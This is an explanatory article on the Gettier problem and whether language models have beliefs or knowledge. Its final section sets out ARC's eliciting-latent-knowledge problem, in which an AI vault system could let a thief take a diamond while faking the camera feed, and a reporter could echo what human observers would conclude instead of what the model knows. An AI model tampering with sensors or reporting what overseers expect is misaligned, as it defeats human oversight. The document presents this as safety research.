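# The Gettier problem and whether AI systems know things

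## Gettier's cases and the attempts to repair the definition of knowledge

The Gettier problem in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, is that people can hold a true belief for good reasons and still not seem to have knowledge, because the belief is true by luck. It is named after the American philosopher Edmund Gettier. His paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) described two such cases in under three pages, and almost all epistemologists took them to refute a standard definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Philosophers have since proposed many replacements, but none has won general acceptance.

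The knowledge at issue is knowledge *that* something is so, as when Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician. Being acquainted with Alyssa is a different matter. On the definition Gettier attacked, justified true belief, a person S knows a proposition p if and only if:

1. p is true,
2. S believes that p, and
3. S is justified in believing that p.

The truth condition means that nobody knew Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, however sure they felt. Belief here means outright belief, which is firmer than thinking something fairly likely. Justification is harder to define. Internalists hold that it depends only on the believer's internal states, such as experiences and memories, while externalists also count outside facts, such as how often the believer's methods lead to the truth. Having good reasons is not enough if the belief does not rest on them. In an example from the Stanford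 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then decides that it is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. Her belief lacks what philosophers call the basing relation, the right link between a belief and the reasons for it.

### The ten coins, and the Ford or Barcelona

Gettier relies on two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if someone has a justified belief, sees that another claim follows from it, and accepts that claim for that reason, they are justified in believing that claim too. Rejecting the first assumption would avoid the problem, but it would leave us knowing next to nothing about the world, because our evidence almost never guarantees that our beliefs about it are true.

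In the first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. From this Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His conclusion is true and he believes it on good grounds, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, not the ones he counted.

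In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember, and has just offered Smith a lift in one. Smith has another friend, Brown, and no idea where Brown is. Smith picks a city at random and forms the sentence "Either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona". An either-or sentence is true if one half of it is true, so this one follows from Jones's owning a Ford, and Smith accepts it on that basis. But Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, while Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. Smith therefore has a justified true belief but does not know that the sentence is true.

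In *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski (1994) gives a recipe for cases like these. She starts with a belief that is justified enough for knowledge and supposes that bad luck makes it false. She then adds a separate stroke of good luck that makes the belief true after all, without changing the justification. Smith's bad luck is that the car is rented, and his good luck is Brown's trip. His evidence is just as strong, but it has nothing to do with why his belief is true.

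A Gettier case differs from a lucky guess. Suppose two people both believe, at noon, that it is noon. One has no clock and no view of the sky, and guesses. The other reads the time off a clock that had always been right until it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Both are correct by luck. The guesser has no justification, so the old definition already denies that the guesser knows the time. The clock reader meets all three conditions, so only the clock reader is a Gettier case and a problem for the definition.

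The stopped clock comes from Bertrand Russell, who used it in 1948. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara had a similar case around 770, about a traveller who sees a mirage and then finds real water under a rock there. The definition of knowledge as justified true belief is more recent than its reputation suggests. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, examined nine English-language textbooks from 1899 to 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge; many philosophers of the period thought knowing was a basic act of mind, different in kind from believing. He traces the search for necessary and sufficient conditions to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. A. J. Ayer proposed something close to justified true belief in a 1947 lecture, A. D. Woozley listed similar conditions in a 1949 textbook, and Norman Malcolm tested such conditions against invented stories about whether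 a gorge would have water in it. Malcolm taught at Cornell, where Gettier was a graduate student, and Gettier credited him with a "dominant influence". Gettier tentatively attributes the definition to Plato in a footnote, but according to Verhaegh this attribution also goes back to rereadings of the dialogues in the 1950s. Earlier scholars had generally read Plato as separating knowledge from belief altogether.

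### False premises, causes and reliability

In both of Gettier's cases Smith reasons through a falsehood, so an obvious repair is to add a fourth condition that S must not infer p from anything false. This is too strict. If Smith were sitting with Brown in a Barcelona café, still wrongly convinced that Jones owns a Ford, he would have two ways to infer "Either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona". One of them is sound, so he would surely know it. A looser condition forbids only falsehoods that the justification needs, but it still doesn't exclude cases with no false premise. The philosopher Brian Skyrms supplied one, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* retells. A pyromaniac knows that matches of a certain brand have always lit, and concludes that the next one will. This match has impurities and would have failed, except that a freak burst of radiation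 ignites it as he strikes it. His evidence is all true, but his conclusion is true only by luck.

Alvin Goldman gave a different diagnosis in 1967. Neither Brown's being in Barcelona nor the coins in Smith's pocket helped cause Smith's beliefs. Goldman therefore proposed that knowledge requires the right kind of causal link between a belief and the fact that makes it true, such as perception, memory or sound inference about causes. This handles both of Gettier's cases and the café case, where Smith can see Brown across the table.

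The best-known counterexample is the fake-barn case, which Goldman himself published in 1976. Henry is driving through a county where, unknown to him, someone has put up façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes it is a barn. The barn causes his belief through ordinary eyesight, and he does not infer it from anything false. Most epistemologists have still judged that he does not know it is a barn, because the same glance would have misled him at almost any other point on the drive.

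Another way to strengthen the definition uses reliability, the share of a source's or method's results that are true. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. This ties justification to truth more firmly than appealing to how things seem to the believer. It also explains what is wrong with guessing. But a reliable process can still go wrong on a particular occasion, and the resulting belief can be true by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes a counterexample by William Harper that returns to Jones's car. Smith has seen the title to Jones's Ford Pinto and rode in it that morning. At noon a bomb vaporises the Pinto, and at the same moment Jones wins a Ford Falcon in the state lottery. An hour later Smith believes, through a perfectly reliable process, that Jones owns a Ford, which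 is true only because Jones won the Falcon.

### Sensitivity and safety

Later repairs ask what would have happened in other circumstances. Robert Nozick's condition of 1981, sensitivity, is the conditional

**If p were false, S would not believe p** (in symbols, ¬p □→ ¬B(p)),

where the arrow stands for "would" and S's method of forming the belief stays the same. To test it, one looks at the situation most like the actual one in which p is false. Smith fails the test in the Barcelona case: had Brown been in Madrid, the sentence would have been false and Smith would have believed it anyway.

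Sensitivity demands too much. Someone sitting in a coffee shop can know that they are there, which entails that they are not at home in bed having a lifelike dream of one. But if they were dreaming, they would still believe they were not, so their belief that they are not dreaming is insensitive. If knowledge requires sensitivity, they can know that they are in the shop but cannot know what plainly follows from it. Nozick accepted this result. Most epistemologists reject it because they want deduction to extend knowledge, much as Gettier assumed it extends justification. Jonathan Vogel gave a more ordinary counterexample. We know that not all seventy-two players in a golf tournament will hit a hole-in-one at a very hard hole. Yet if they were all about to do it, we would still believe that they would not, so this belief is insensitive too.

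Safety turns the conditional round:

**If S were to believe p, p would be true** (B(p) □→ p).

Again S must form the belief in the same way as in the actual case. This formula is Ernest Sosa's, and it counts a belief as safe if it could not easily have been false. The two conditionals are not equivalent, because a "would" conditional can be true when its contrapositive is false. Suppose that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone. It does not follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have too. The possibility of dreaming no longer rules out knowledge, because a world in which one dreams the whole coffee shop is very different from the actual one. The belief about the golfers is also safe.

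The fake-barn case shows what safety adds to the earlier repairs. Henry relies on no false premises, has the right causal link to the barn, and sees well. But his belief is unsafe, because a few hundred metres down the road he would have formed the same belief in the same way about a painted board. The belief in Russell's clock case is also unsafe, since a glance a few minutes earlier or later would have given the wrong time.

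How much nearby error is too much? Sosa and Timothy Williamson allow none in any close situation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, while Duncan Pritchard allows a little, provided it does not occur in the very closest ones. Both answers run into trouble:

- If a little error is acceptable, then someone who believes that their lottery ticket will lose may know it before the draw, since in the overwhelming majority of nearby situations it does lose. Many epistemologists deny that anyone knows this. The belief is highly probable, but it is not a Gettier case of the usual kind. No bad luck has broken the link between evidence and truth. The evidence only ever gave odds.
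- If no error is acceptable, the barns cause a new problem. Suppose all the façades are red and Mary looks at a real blue barn. She could not easily be wrong that it is a blue barn, but she could easily be wrong, elsewhere on the road, that something is a barn. She would know that it is a blue barn and not know that it is a barn.

Safety also has difficulty with truths that could not have been otherwise, such as those of arithmetic. No one can falsely believe a true sum, so even a correct guess counts as safe. Pritchard responds by assessing the method used to form the belief instead of the single proposition. The method must not easily lead the person to a false belief about something else.

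Avram Hiller and Ram Neta found a more direct counterexample by changing one half of Gettier's sentence. Smith, still deceived about the Ford, now deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Smith knows nothing about Brown's musical talent, but Brown has none and does not win in any remotely similar world. The belief is therefore true in every nearby situation, which makes it safe on either version. Yet given Smith's evidence, its truth is just as accidental as that of the belief about Barcelona.

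### Intellectual virtue, and why the cases keep coming back

Smith seems to deserve no credit for the truth of the Grammy belief. Virtue accounts address this by defining knowledge as reaching the truth *because of* an intellectual ability, such as good eyesight or careful reasoning. Sosa compares knowing to archery. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. Likewise, Smith's intellectual ability does not explain why the Grammy belief is true.

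The barn case is awkward for an ability account, which seems bound to say that Henry knows, since his eyesight does lead him to the truth about the barn in front of him. Testimony raises the opposite problem, because a young child who learns something from a truthful adult apparently knows it, though most of the credit belongs to the adult. Weakening the ability requirement makes it easier to count the child as knowing but harder to deny that Henry knows. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, concludes that we have two separate intuitions, one that knowledge excludes luck and one that it comes from ability, and that no single condition will satisfy both.

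Zagzebski has a general explanation for these failures. Suppose knowledge is true belief plus some further ingredient, x. If x makes truth likely without guaranteeing it, some false beliefs will have x, and her recipe can turn one of them into a Gettier case. She applies this to Alvin Plantinga's theory, in which x is the proper working of one's faculties in a suitable environment. Mary, whose eyesight is good but not perfect, sees a man in her husband's usual chair in dim light and takes him for her husband. The man is her husband's brother, whom she has every reason to think is in Australia. But her husband is also in the room, out of her sight on the other side, so her belief that he is in the living room is true.

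Each way out has a drawback. If x guarantees truth, hardly any belief will have it, and if x is made too independent of truth, knowledge becomes mostly luck anyway. Writing the absence of luck into the definition names the problem without explaining it. The strict form of safety is a partial exception. A false belief can never be safe in that sense, because the actual situation counts as one of the close ones, so the recipe has no false belief to start from. The Grammy sentence still meets the strict condition.

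### Philosophers and laypeople who disagree

Crispin Sartwell rejected the whole project. In *Knowledge Is Merely True Belief* (1991), he argued that justification is our means of reaching true belief, which is the goal, and is not part of knowledge itself. Some ordinary usage supports him. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria will probably count the right answers and not ask for reasons. But on this view Smith knows about Barcelona, and so does anyone who becomes convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails and is right. Most philosophers who accept this undemanding sense of "know" think there is also a stricter one, and Gettier's cases concern the stricter one. Stephen Hetherington takes the milder position that Gettier's Smith does know, but only by luck. *Combating anti anti-luck epistemology* calls this the "Knowing Luckily Proposal".

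Williamson, by contrast, thinks knowledge cannot be broken down into belief plus other parts, and he takes decades of failed repairs and counterexamples as good evidence of this. He uses safety, but not as a test that someone could apply without already having the concept of knowledge. Which situations count as similar enough to matter depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows. This protects his account from many of the usual counterexamples, but it also means the account will not settle disputed cases.

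Another doubt is whether people outside philosophy departments share Gettier's verdict. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave a Gettier case to 23 Rutgers undergraduates of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi descent, and 61% said that the character "really knows". In 2012 Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman told people about Katie, who leaves a pen on her table and goes to shower. One burglar steals the pen and another absent-mindedly leaves an identical one in its place. Of the people asked, 69% said Katie really knows that there is a pen on the table.

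In *A conspicuous art*, Turri suspected that readers were missing the two strokes of luck, so he split such stories into three screens and asked at each stage whether the belief was true at that point. In one story, Robert tells his guests that there is an 1804 silver dollar in his library. A thief has just taken the coin he had on display, but another has lain hidden in the fireplace mortar since the house was built. Only 11% said that Robert knows. In a control version, the displayed coin just falls onto the rug, and 84% said he knows, so the three-stage format does not by itself push people towards denying knowledge. In Turri's rerun of the original story about Katie, where a burglar left the replacement pen, 57% said she knows. When her husband left it instead, 24% did.

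His most careful comparison used a single source of luck, vibrations from passing traffic, and varied only what they did to a woman's pen while she was in the shower:

| What happens | Share answering "really knows" |
|---|---|
| Nothing happens to the pen | 81% |
| A hidden second pen drops onto the table beside the first | 76% |
| The first pen falls off and the hidden one lands on the table, told all at once | 48% |
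| The same events, told in three stages | 29% |
| The first pen falls off and nothing replaces it | 16% |

The figure was lower for the Gettier version, at 29% compared with 48%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Turri also ran the silver-dollar story with people in India, changing the theft to a forged coin, and 15% credited Robert with knowledge. That result excludes 54 of the 81 participants because they failed the comprehension questions. Including them raises the figure to 33%, still well below the 61% reported in 2001.

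In a much larger study, *Registered Replication Report*, Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) tested 4,724 people in 19 regions on three stories. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in ordinary cases of justified true belief than in Gettier cases. So the tendency to deny knowledge in Gettier cases is not confined to philosophers, though the verdict is far from unanimous. The effect also varied by story, and was weakest for one in which a man correctly identifies an animal surrounded by near-identical animals of another species. This story has the same structure as the fake-barn case, which also divides philosophers. Turri notes that many of them think the person looking at the real barn does know. The fake-barn case, the one most often used to argue for safety, is therefore considerably less secure than the ten-coins case.

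## Whether a language model knows what it correctly says

On nearly every account of knowledge, whoever knows something also believes it. Some philosophers think that language models, the text-predicting AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no beliefs. If so, their correct answers cannot be Gettier cases, because the models lack the belief that knowledge requires, whether or not luck is involved. Others think that models believe and know things much as people do. Still others point out that models often reach the truth in ways unconnected with the reasons they give, and conclude that these successes are a kind of luck. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute over models' abilities to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, so more capable models may not end it.

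### Speech without belief

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without regard for its truth. A liar needs a view of the truth in order to hide it, but a language model only estimates which words are likely to come next, in the same way whether the result is true or false. They therefore also object to "hallucination", the usual name for a false statement that a model presents as fact, because the word suggests that the model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it.

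The charge is about what a model says, though, and does not by itself rule out that the model has beliefs. A student who bluffs through an essay on a book he hasn't read still has beliefs, perhaps even some about the book. Hicks, Humphries and Slater say that a model has no attitude towards the truth *if* it is not an agent, and they leave open whether it is one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), arguing that a sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its speaker has certain intentions, and that models have none. Suppose Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to be talking about the sports equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said is false, so her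 intention settles what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any set of sounds or marks could belong to countless possible languages. They argue that training on text gives a model information about how strings of characters relate to one another, but not that any string refers to something. They conclude that a model lacks even implicit beliefs about the things its words seem to name. Pritchard also denies that models have beliefs.

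On this view, a chatbot's sentence is like an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form English words. Readers give the sentence what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They can still learn from the sentence that, for example, bats fly, but any knowledge belongs to them and not to the chatbot.

Both premises can be challenged. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that the outputs have meaning, and discusses a doctor who accidentally says something they did not mean. Such slips suggest that words can have a meaning their speaker never intended. The premise about training is also weaker than it was, since many current models learn from images as well as text. But showing that the outputs have meaning would not establish that models have beliefs, since even a road sign has meaning without having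 beliefs.

### The case for belief and knowledge

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever defend the opposite extreme, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that can assert, believe, know, want and plan. They start from an ordinary description in which someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it understands the question and answers correctly. If this description is accurate, they argue, it follows that ChatGPT can do much else. They argue for all the abilities together because each supports the others. It is easier to credit something with beliefs if it acts, with actions if it has reasons, and with reasons if it can state them.

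Cappelen and Dever argue that describing a language model as a next-word predictor may be correct but incomplete, just as Michael Jordan is a basketball player and also many other things. Mistakes do not show that a model has no mind either, since young children invent things and give irrelevant answers, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Some object that models lack justification, or any connection between words and the world. Cappelen and Dever reply that either models have these things or a mind does not need them. But if knowledge does not require justification, only true belief, as Sartwell held, then there is no Gettier problem for models or for anyone else.

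People naturally say ChatGPT "answered the question", but this doesn't decide between the two accounts, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye can agree that people say it and explain it as pretence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), which concerns research into models' internal workings, calls it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs. It describes a more empirical approach, in which researchers look inside models for states that work like beliefs and compare them with what the models output.

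### Five definitions and a platypus

Researchers who test language models had long used "knowledge" loosely, often to mean the ability to complete a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is ...". In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) restated five philosophical definitions of knowledge as conditions for a model to meet, and asked philosophers and computer scientists how much they agreed with each definition.

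| Definition | What a model must satisfy to know p | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model believes it, believes whatever follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | p is true, and the model is confident of it and has a justification | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
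| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | believing p leads to correct predictions about relevant matters | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Fierro and colleagues then tried some of the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model failed the true-belief definition. When asked for a step-by-step explanation, however, it defined mammals, listed the features that platypuses share with them, and mentioned that platypuses lack some of the usual ones. The researchers judged these steps correct and concluded that the model knew the claim on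 the justified-belief definition. It also met the prediction definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right.

The fail and the pass are both open to question. "Mammals do not lay eggs" is usually a generalisation that allows exceptions, like "birds fly", and read that way it involves no contradiction. People would fail the strict test too, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The pass is doubtful because the model wrote its explanation in reply to a separate prompt. This shows that the model could produce a justification, but not that its original "yes" was based on one, as the basing relation requires.

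The survey had 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Asked whether models know things now, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes, compared with 31% and 34% of computer scientists. Asked whether models could know things in theory, 33% of philosophers said no and 24% said yes, compared with 21% and 55% of computer scientists. Fewer people in both groups said no to the second question, so part of the resistance was specific to the models of 2024.

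A later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), asked about intelligence instead. About 71% of respondents did not consider current systems intelligent, and the share who did fell between the shares who called ants and amoebas intelligent. Someone can deny that a system is intelligent and still grant that it knows some facts, so this result does not update the 2024 figures. Both surveys are older than today's models.

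### Testing for belief

Consistency is one sign of belief. If a model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it should draw on that fact across many related questions, not only when the wording is familiar. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test that separates a model's honesty from its accuracy, reports that larger models pass consistency checks more often. It also acknowledges that whether models have beliefs is still debated.

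Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how well one belief holds up alongside a model's others. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. To measure this, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to sort statements into those it believes, disbelieves or leaves undecided. The stability of a believed statement P is

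**γ(P) = the share of other statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t**,

where x ranges over everything the model believes or leaves undecided, Pr(P | x) is the estimated support for P given x, and t is the lowest support that any of its believed statements has. A score of 1 means that none of these other statements pushes P down to the threshold or below it.

Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The researchers then paired beliefs that had similar support but different stability, and challenged the model about each one three times in conversation. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero in 24 of the 36.

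This is some evidence that models have connected, belief-like states, and that how these states fit together affects what the models do. It does not show outright belief, because the probe chooses among three options, so a statement can count as believed with support only a little above one third. Stability also differs from safety. As Dies and colleagues note, a false belief that withstands all counterevidence would be very stable.

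### Right answers with wrong explanations

Even if models have beliefs, they may reach true ones in the wrong way. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested whether a model's explanations are correct when its actions succeed. In each round, the model chose a change to a computer system and stated how the change would work, and the experiment measured the result. One task was to speed up programs by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The model saw only indirect readings from the hardware during this task. The other task was to adjust 24 settings that control how a neural network trains, and there the model could see the network's errors directly.

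| Task | Action improved the result | Explanation matched the measurements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Training a neural network | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

The two gaps differ by 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 33.1 to 91.3, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, though its direction is not. The tasks also differed in ways other than what the model could see, such as how many options it had, so the experiment does not show that visibility caused the reversal. If both percentages for the compiler task count the same rounds, the model acted successfully but gave a wrong explanation in at least 31% of them.

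For one test program, jacobi-2d, the model proposed vectorisation, which lets a processor handle several numbers at once. It predicted that this would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran at most 1.27% faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. The gain probably came from something the experiment did not measure. Chacón Sartori compares this to a Gettier case because the system succeeded through a mechanism disconnected from its explanation.

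*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) found a similar mismatch in the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering. Human annotators checked 437 examples of this reasoning, from ten models, against the passages the questions were based on. When at least one step lacked support from the passage, the final answer was still right 49.5% of the time. The researchers picked examples on which automated judges had disagreed, so this figure does not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

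### Whether a wrong explanation shows luck

A wrong explanation makes a success lucky only if the success depended on it. Ingrid was right by luck because she trusted the black cat. Suppose instead that she had relied on her good evidence about the neighbourhood but cited the cat when a friend asked for her reasons. Her explanation would be just as bad, but her belief would be well founded.

The *GRACE* figure cannot separate these possibilities. Pham and colleagues measured whether each step fits the source passage, which they distinguish from whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. A step marked as faulty may have played no part in the answer, and it may even be true, since they also count a step as unsupported if it brings in outside knowledge.

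Chacón Sartori's two diagnoses are in tension. One is that the compiler successes were lucky because the explanations were wrong. The other is that models lack a proper basing relation, so their actions are not based on their explanations. But if the actions never depended on the explanations, errors in the explanations do not make the successes lucky. The jacobi-2d case can be read either way. The model's belief, if it has one, can be taken to be that vectorisation will speed up the program.

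Suppose first that this belief rested on the prediction about cache misses. The prediction was false, so the belief was true by luck. It is a Gettier case only if the prediction was justified. In the first round, the model might have had sound general grounds for expecting fewer misses. It would then have drawn a true conclusion from a justified but false belief, as Smith did from his belief that Jones owned a Ford. After several rounds in which the miss rate had not changed, the same prediction would be a bad reason. The belief would then be unjustified, so it would not count as knowledge even under the old definition.

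Now suppose the belief rested on something else, and the model mentioned cache misses only to fill out its answer. Programmers have written for decades about which changes speed up which kinds of code, and a model can pick up these patterns in training. Chacón Sartori suggests that the actions succeed because training has given the model "genuine heuristics". If so, the success is what the method usually produces, and is no luckier than that of a craftsman who works well but cannot say why. A reliabilist could count the belief as justified, and a virtue epistemologist might credit it to an ability.

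Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes this sort of support in terms of a "profile" of the routes by which facts can correct an output. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has strong support when it comes from a calibrated instrument, and weak support when a model produces it because such numbers are typical of such reports. A model can also benefit from earlier correction if the people who wrote its training text had tested what they wrote. That would support what the model learned about compilers, but a new fault in this particular program requires a live route, such as running the code and revising the answer. The profile belongs to the model together with its tools and checkers, so the same model can have strong support in one setting and weak support in another.

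Researchers can test what an answer depends on by changing the reason and seeing whether the answer changes. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) did something close to this by giving models "coincidental evidence", which for school mathematics problems was faulty working that happened to end in the right number. Adding it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 7.8% to 84.3% and GPT-4o's from 24% to 54%, so many of the correct answers depended on faulty working. With this working, GPT-3.5's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, almost the same as with correct working, while GPT-4o's was 83%, down from 92.4% with correct working. These successes are lucky, but they are not Gettier cases, because faulty working does not justify an answer. A comparable test for jacobi-2d would be to tell the model that cache misses were already negligible and see whether it still proposed vectorisation.

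### When a model's output passes as evidence

The software around a model can also hide what an answer is based on. An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools, such as databases or other programs, and works from the results. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that common agent software treats every tool result as an observation, even when the tool is itself a language model. In their example, an agent consults a "risk expert", which is another model, about a task. The expert replies that the risk is high, and the agent then relies on this as a fact. They call this semantic laundering, in which a weakly supported claim is treated as well supported because it passed through a tool, although nobody has observed or derived anything new.

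They argue that as long as software treats all tool results alike and lets them affect how firmly the agent asserts its claims, model outputs will end up being used as evidence for other model outputs. Replacing the expert with a better model would not remove this circularity. They propose labeling each tool by whether it observes the world, computes something from observations or generates new claims, and never counting generated claims as observations.

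Romanchuk and Bondar call semantic laundering an architectural version of the Gettier problem, though they add that the effect is "not accidental". The comparison does not quite fit, because on their own account the expert's claim never had adequate support, so if it is true, it is closer to a lucky guess than to a Gettier case. They also refuse to count the quality of the model as support, but a reliabilist would say that an expert model whose assessments are nearly always right does provide justification.

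A slightly different story does give a Gettier case. Suppose an agent can have beliefs, and it believes a tool's report that there are 40 pumps in stock because the tool has returned thousands of accurate records from a warehouse database. This time the database connection has failed, and a language model inside the tool has invented the number. There are in fact 40 pumps. The tool's past accuracy gives the agent good grounds for its belief, but the belief is true only by coincidence.

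## What it means to elicit a model's hidden knowledge

A model may work out things that its answers don't mention. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including what people cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, set out the problem in a December 2021 report. The report's central example leads to a Gettier case, and its account of when a model knows something has many of the same difficulties as earlier definitions of knowledge.

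### The diamond in the vault

In ARC's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI system that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but many of the system's action sequences are too complicated for them to follow. One component, the predictor, uses the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to forecast what the camera would show next. The system then searches for a sequence whose forecast footage people would rate as good. It could therefore choose a sequence that lets a thief take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, because the footage would still look good.

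If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after such a theft, something in its calculations must reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information with a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. People cannot supply the right answers about tampering they cannot detect, so they can only train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers the hard ones correctly.

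To show how this could fail, the ARC report supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's network might record what is at each point (x, y, z) in space. A person's might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". Two very different reporters could connect them. A direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and gives the matching value. A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. If z is the predictor's internal state and v is the actions and footage, then

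**direct translator: answer = T(z)**

**human simulator: answer = H(v)**

where T translates the predictor's state into human terms and H is a person's reasoning from what they see. In the easy cases people judge correctly, so T(z) and H(v) are the same. Training scores only the answers, and therefore cannot tell the two reporters apart. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator even scores higher, because it reproduces them.

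Better training examples can rule out some bad reporters, but not all of them. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. An operator deliberately exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator can label this example correctly, which penalises a reporter that copies the observer. But a reporter that simulated a person who checked all hundred flaws would pass, even though it would miss an attack that relied on physics no person understands.

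### Right about the diamond by luck

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the two reporters' answers when the diamond is safe and when a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The table below adds the cases where the thief has done only one of these. It assumes that the fake picture always shows a diamond, that nobody watching can tell it is fake, and that the predictor keeps an accurate record of the diamond's location.

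| Camera | Diamond | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" | Person watching the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Present | Yes | Yes | Knows it is there |
| Working | Gone | No | No | Knows it is gone |
| Faked | Present | Yes | Yes | True belief, but a Gettier case |
| Faked | Gone | No | Yes | False belief |

The reporters give different answers only when the picture is fake and the diamond is gone, which is the case that concerns ARC most. If the picture is fake but the diamond is still there, both answer "yes". The direct translator answers from the predictor's record, which has the diamond on its pedestal. The human simulator is right by luck, because it bases its answer on the diamond shown in the fake picture.

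A person watching the screen is right by luck too. They have good reason to trust a camera that has always worked, and their belief is true, but the picture would look the same wherever the diamond was. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, described a similar case two months before ARC's report. A soldier in a tank is aiming at a building when a usually accurate data feed indicates that there are people in front of it. An enemy has secretly replaced the feed with a false one, but civilians really are walking past. Devitt calls this a Gettier case and uses Nozick's conditions to argue that the soldier lacks knowledge because they would have believed the same thing if nobody had been there.

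It is less clear whether the human simulator is itself in a Gettier case. Even if it has beliefs, it answers without using information about the tampering that another part of the same system has. If that information undermines its justification, its "yes" is closer to a lucky guess.

Either way, the answer fails the sensitivity condition, which here becomes

**If the diamond were gone, the reporter would not answer "yes".**

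When the picture is fake, the most similar situation without the diamond has the same picture, so the human simulator would still say "yes", while the direct translator would say "no". The simulator's answer may be insensitive even when the camera is working. A theft that left an empty pedestal on the screen would make the simulator say "no", but this system chooses actions for the footage they lead to. Its search would be likely to select a plan that lost the diamond only if the plan also faked the picture, so the most similar situation without the diamond may be one in which the camera no longer works.

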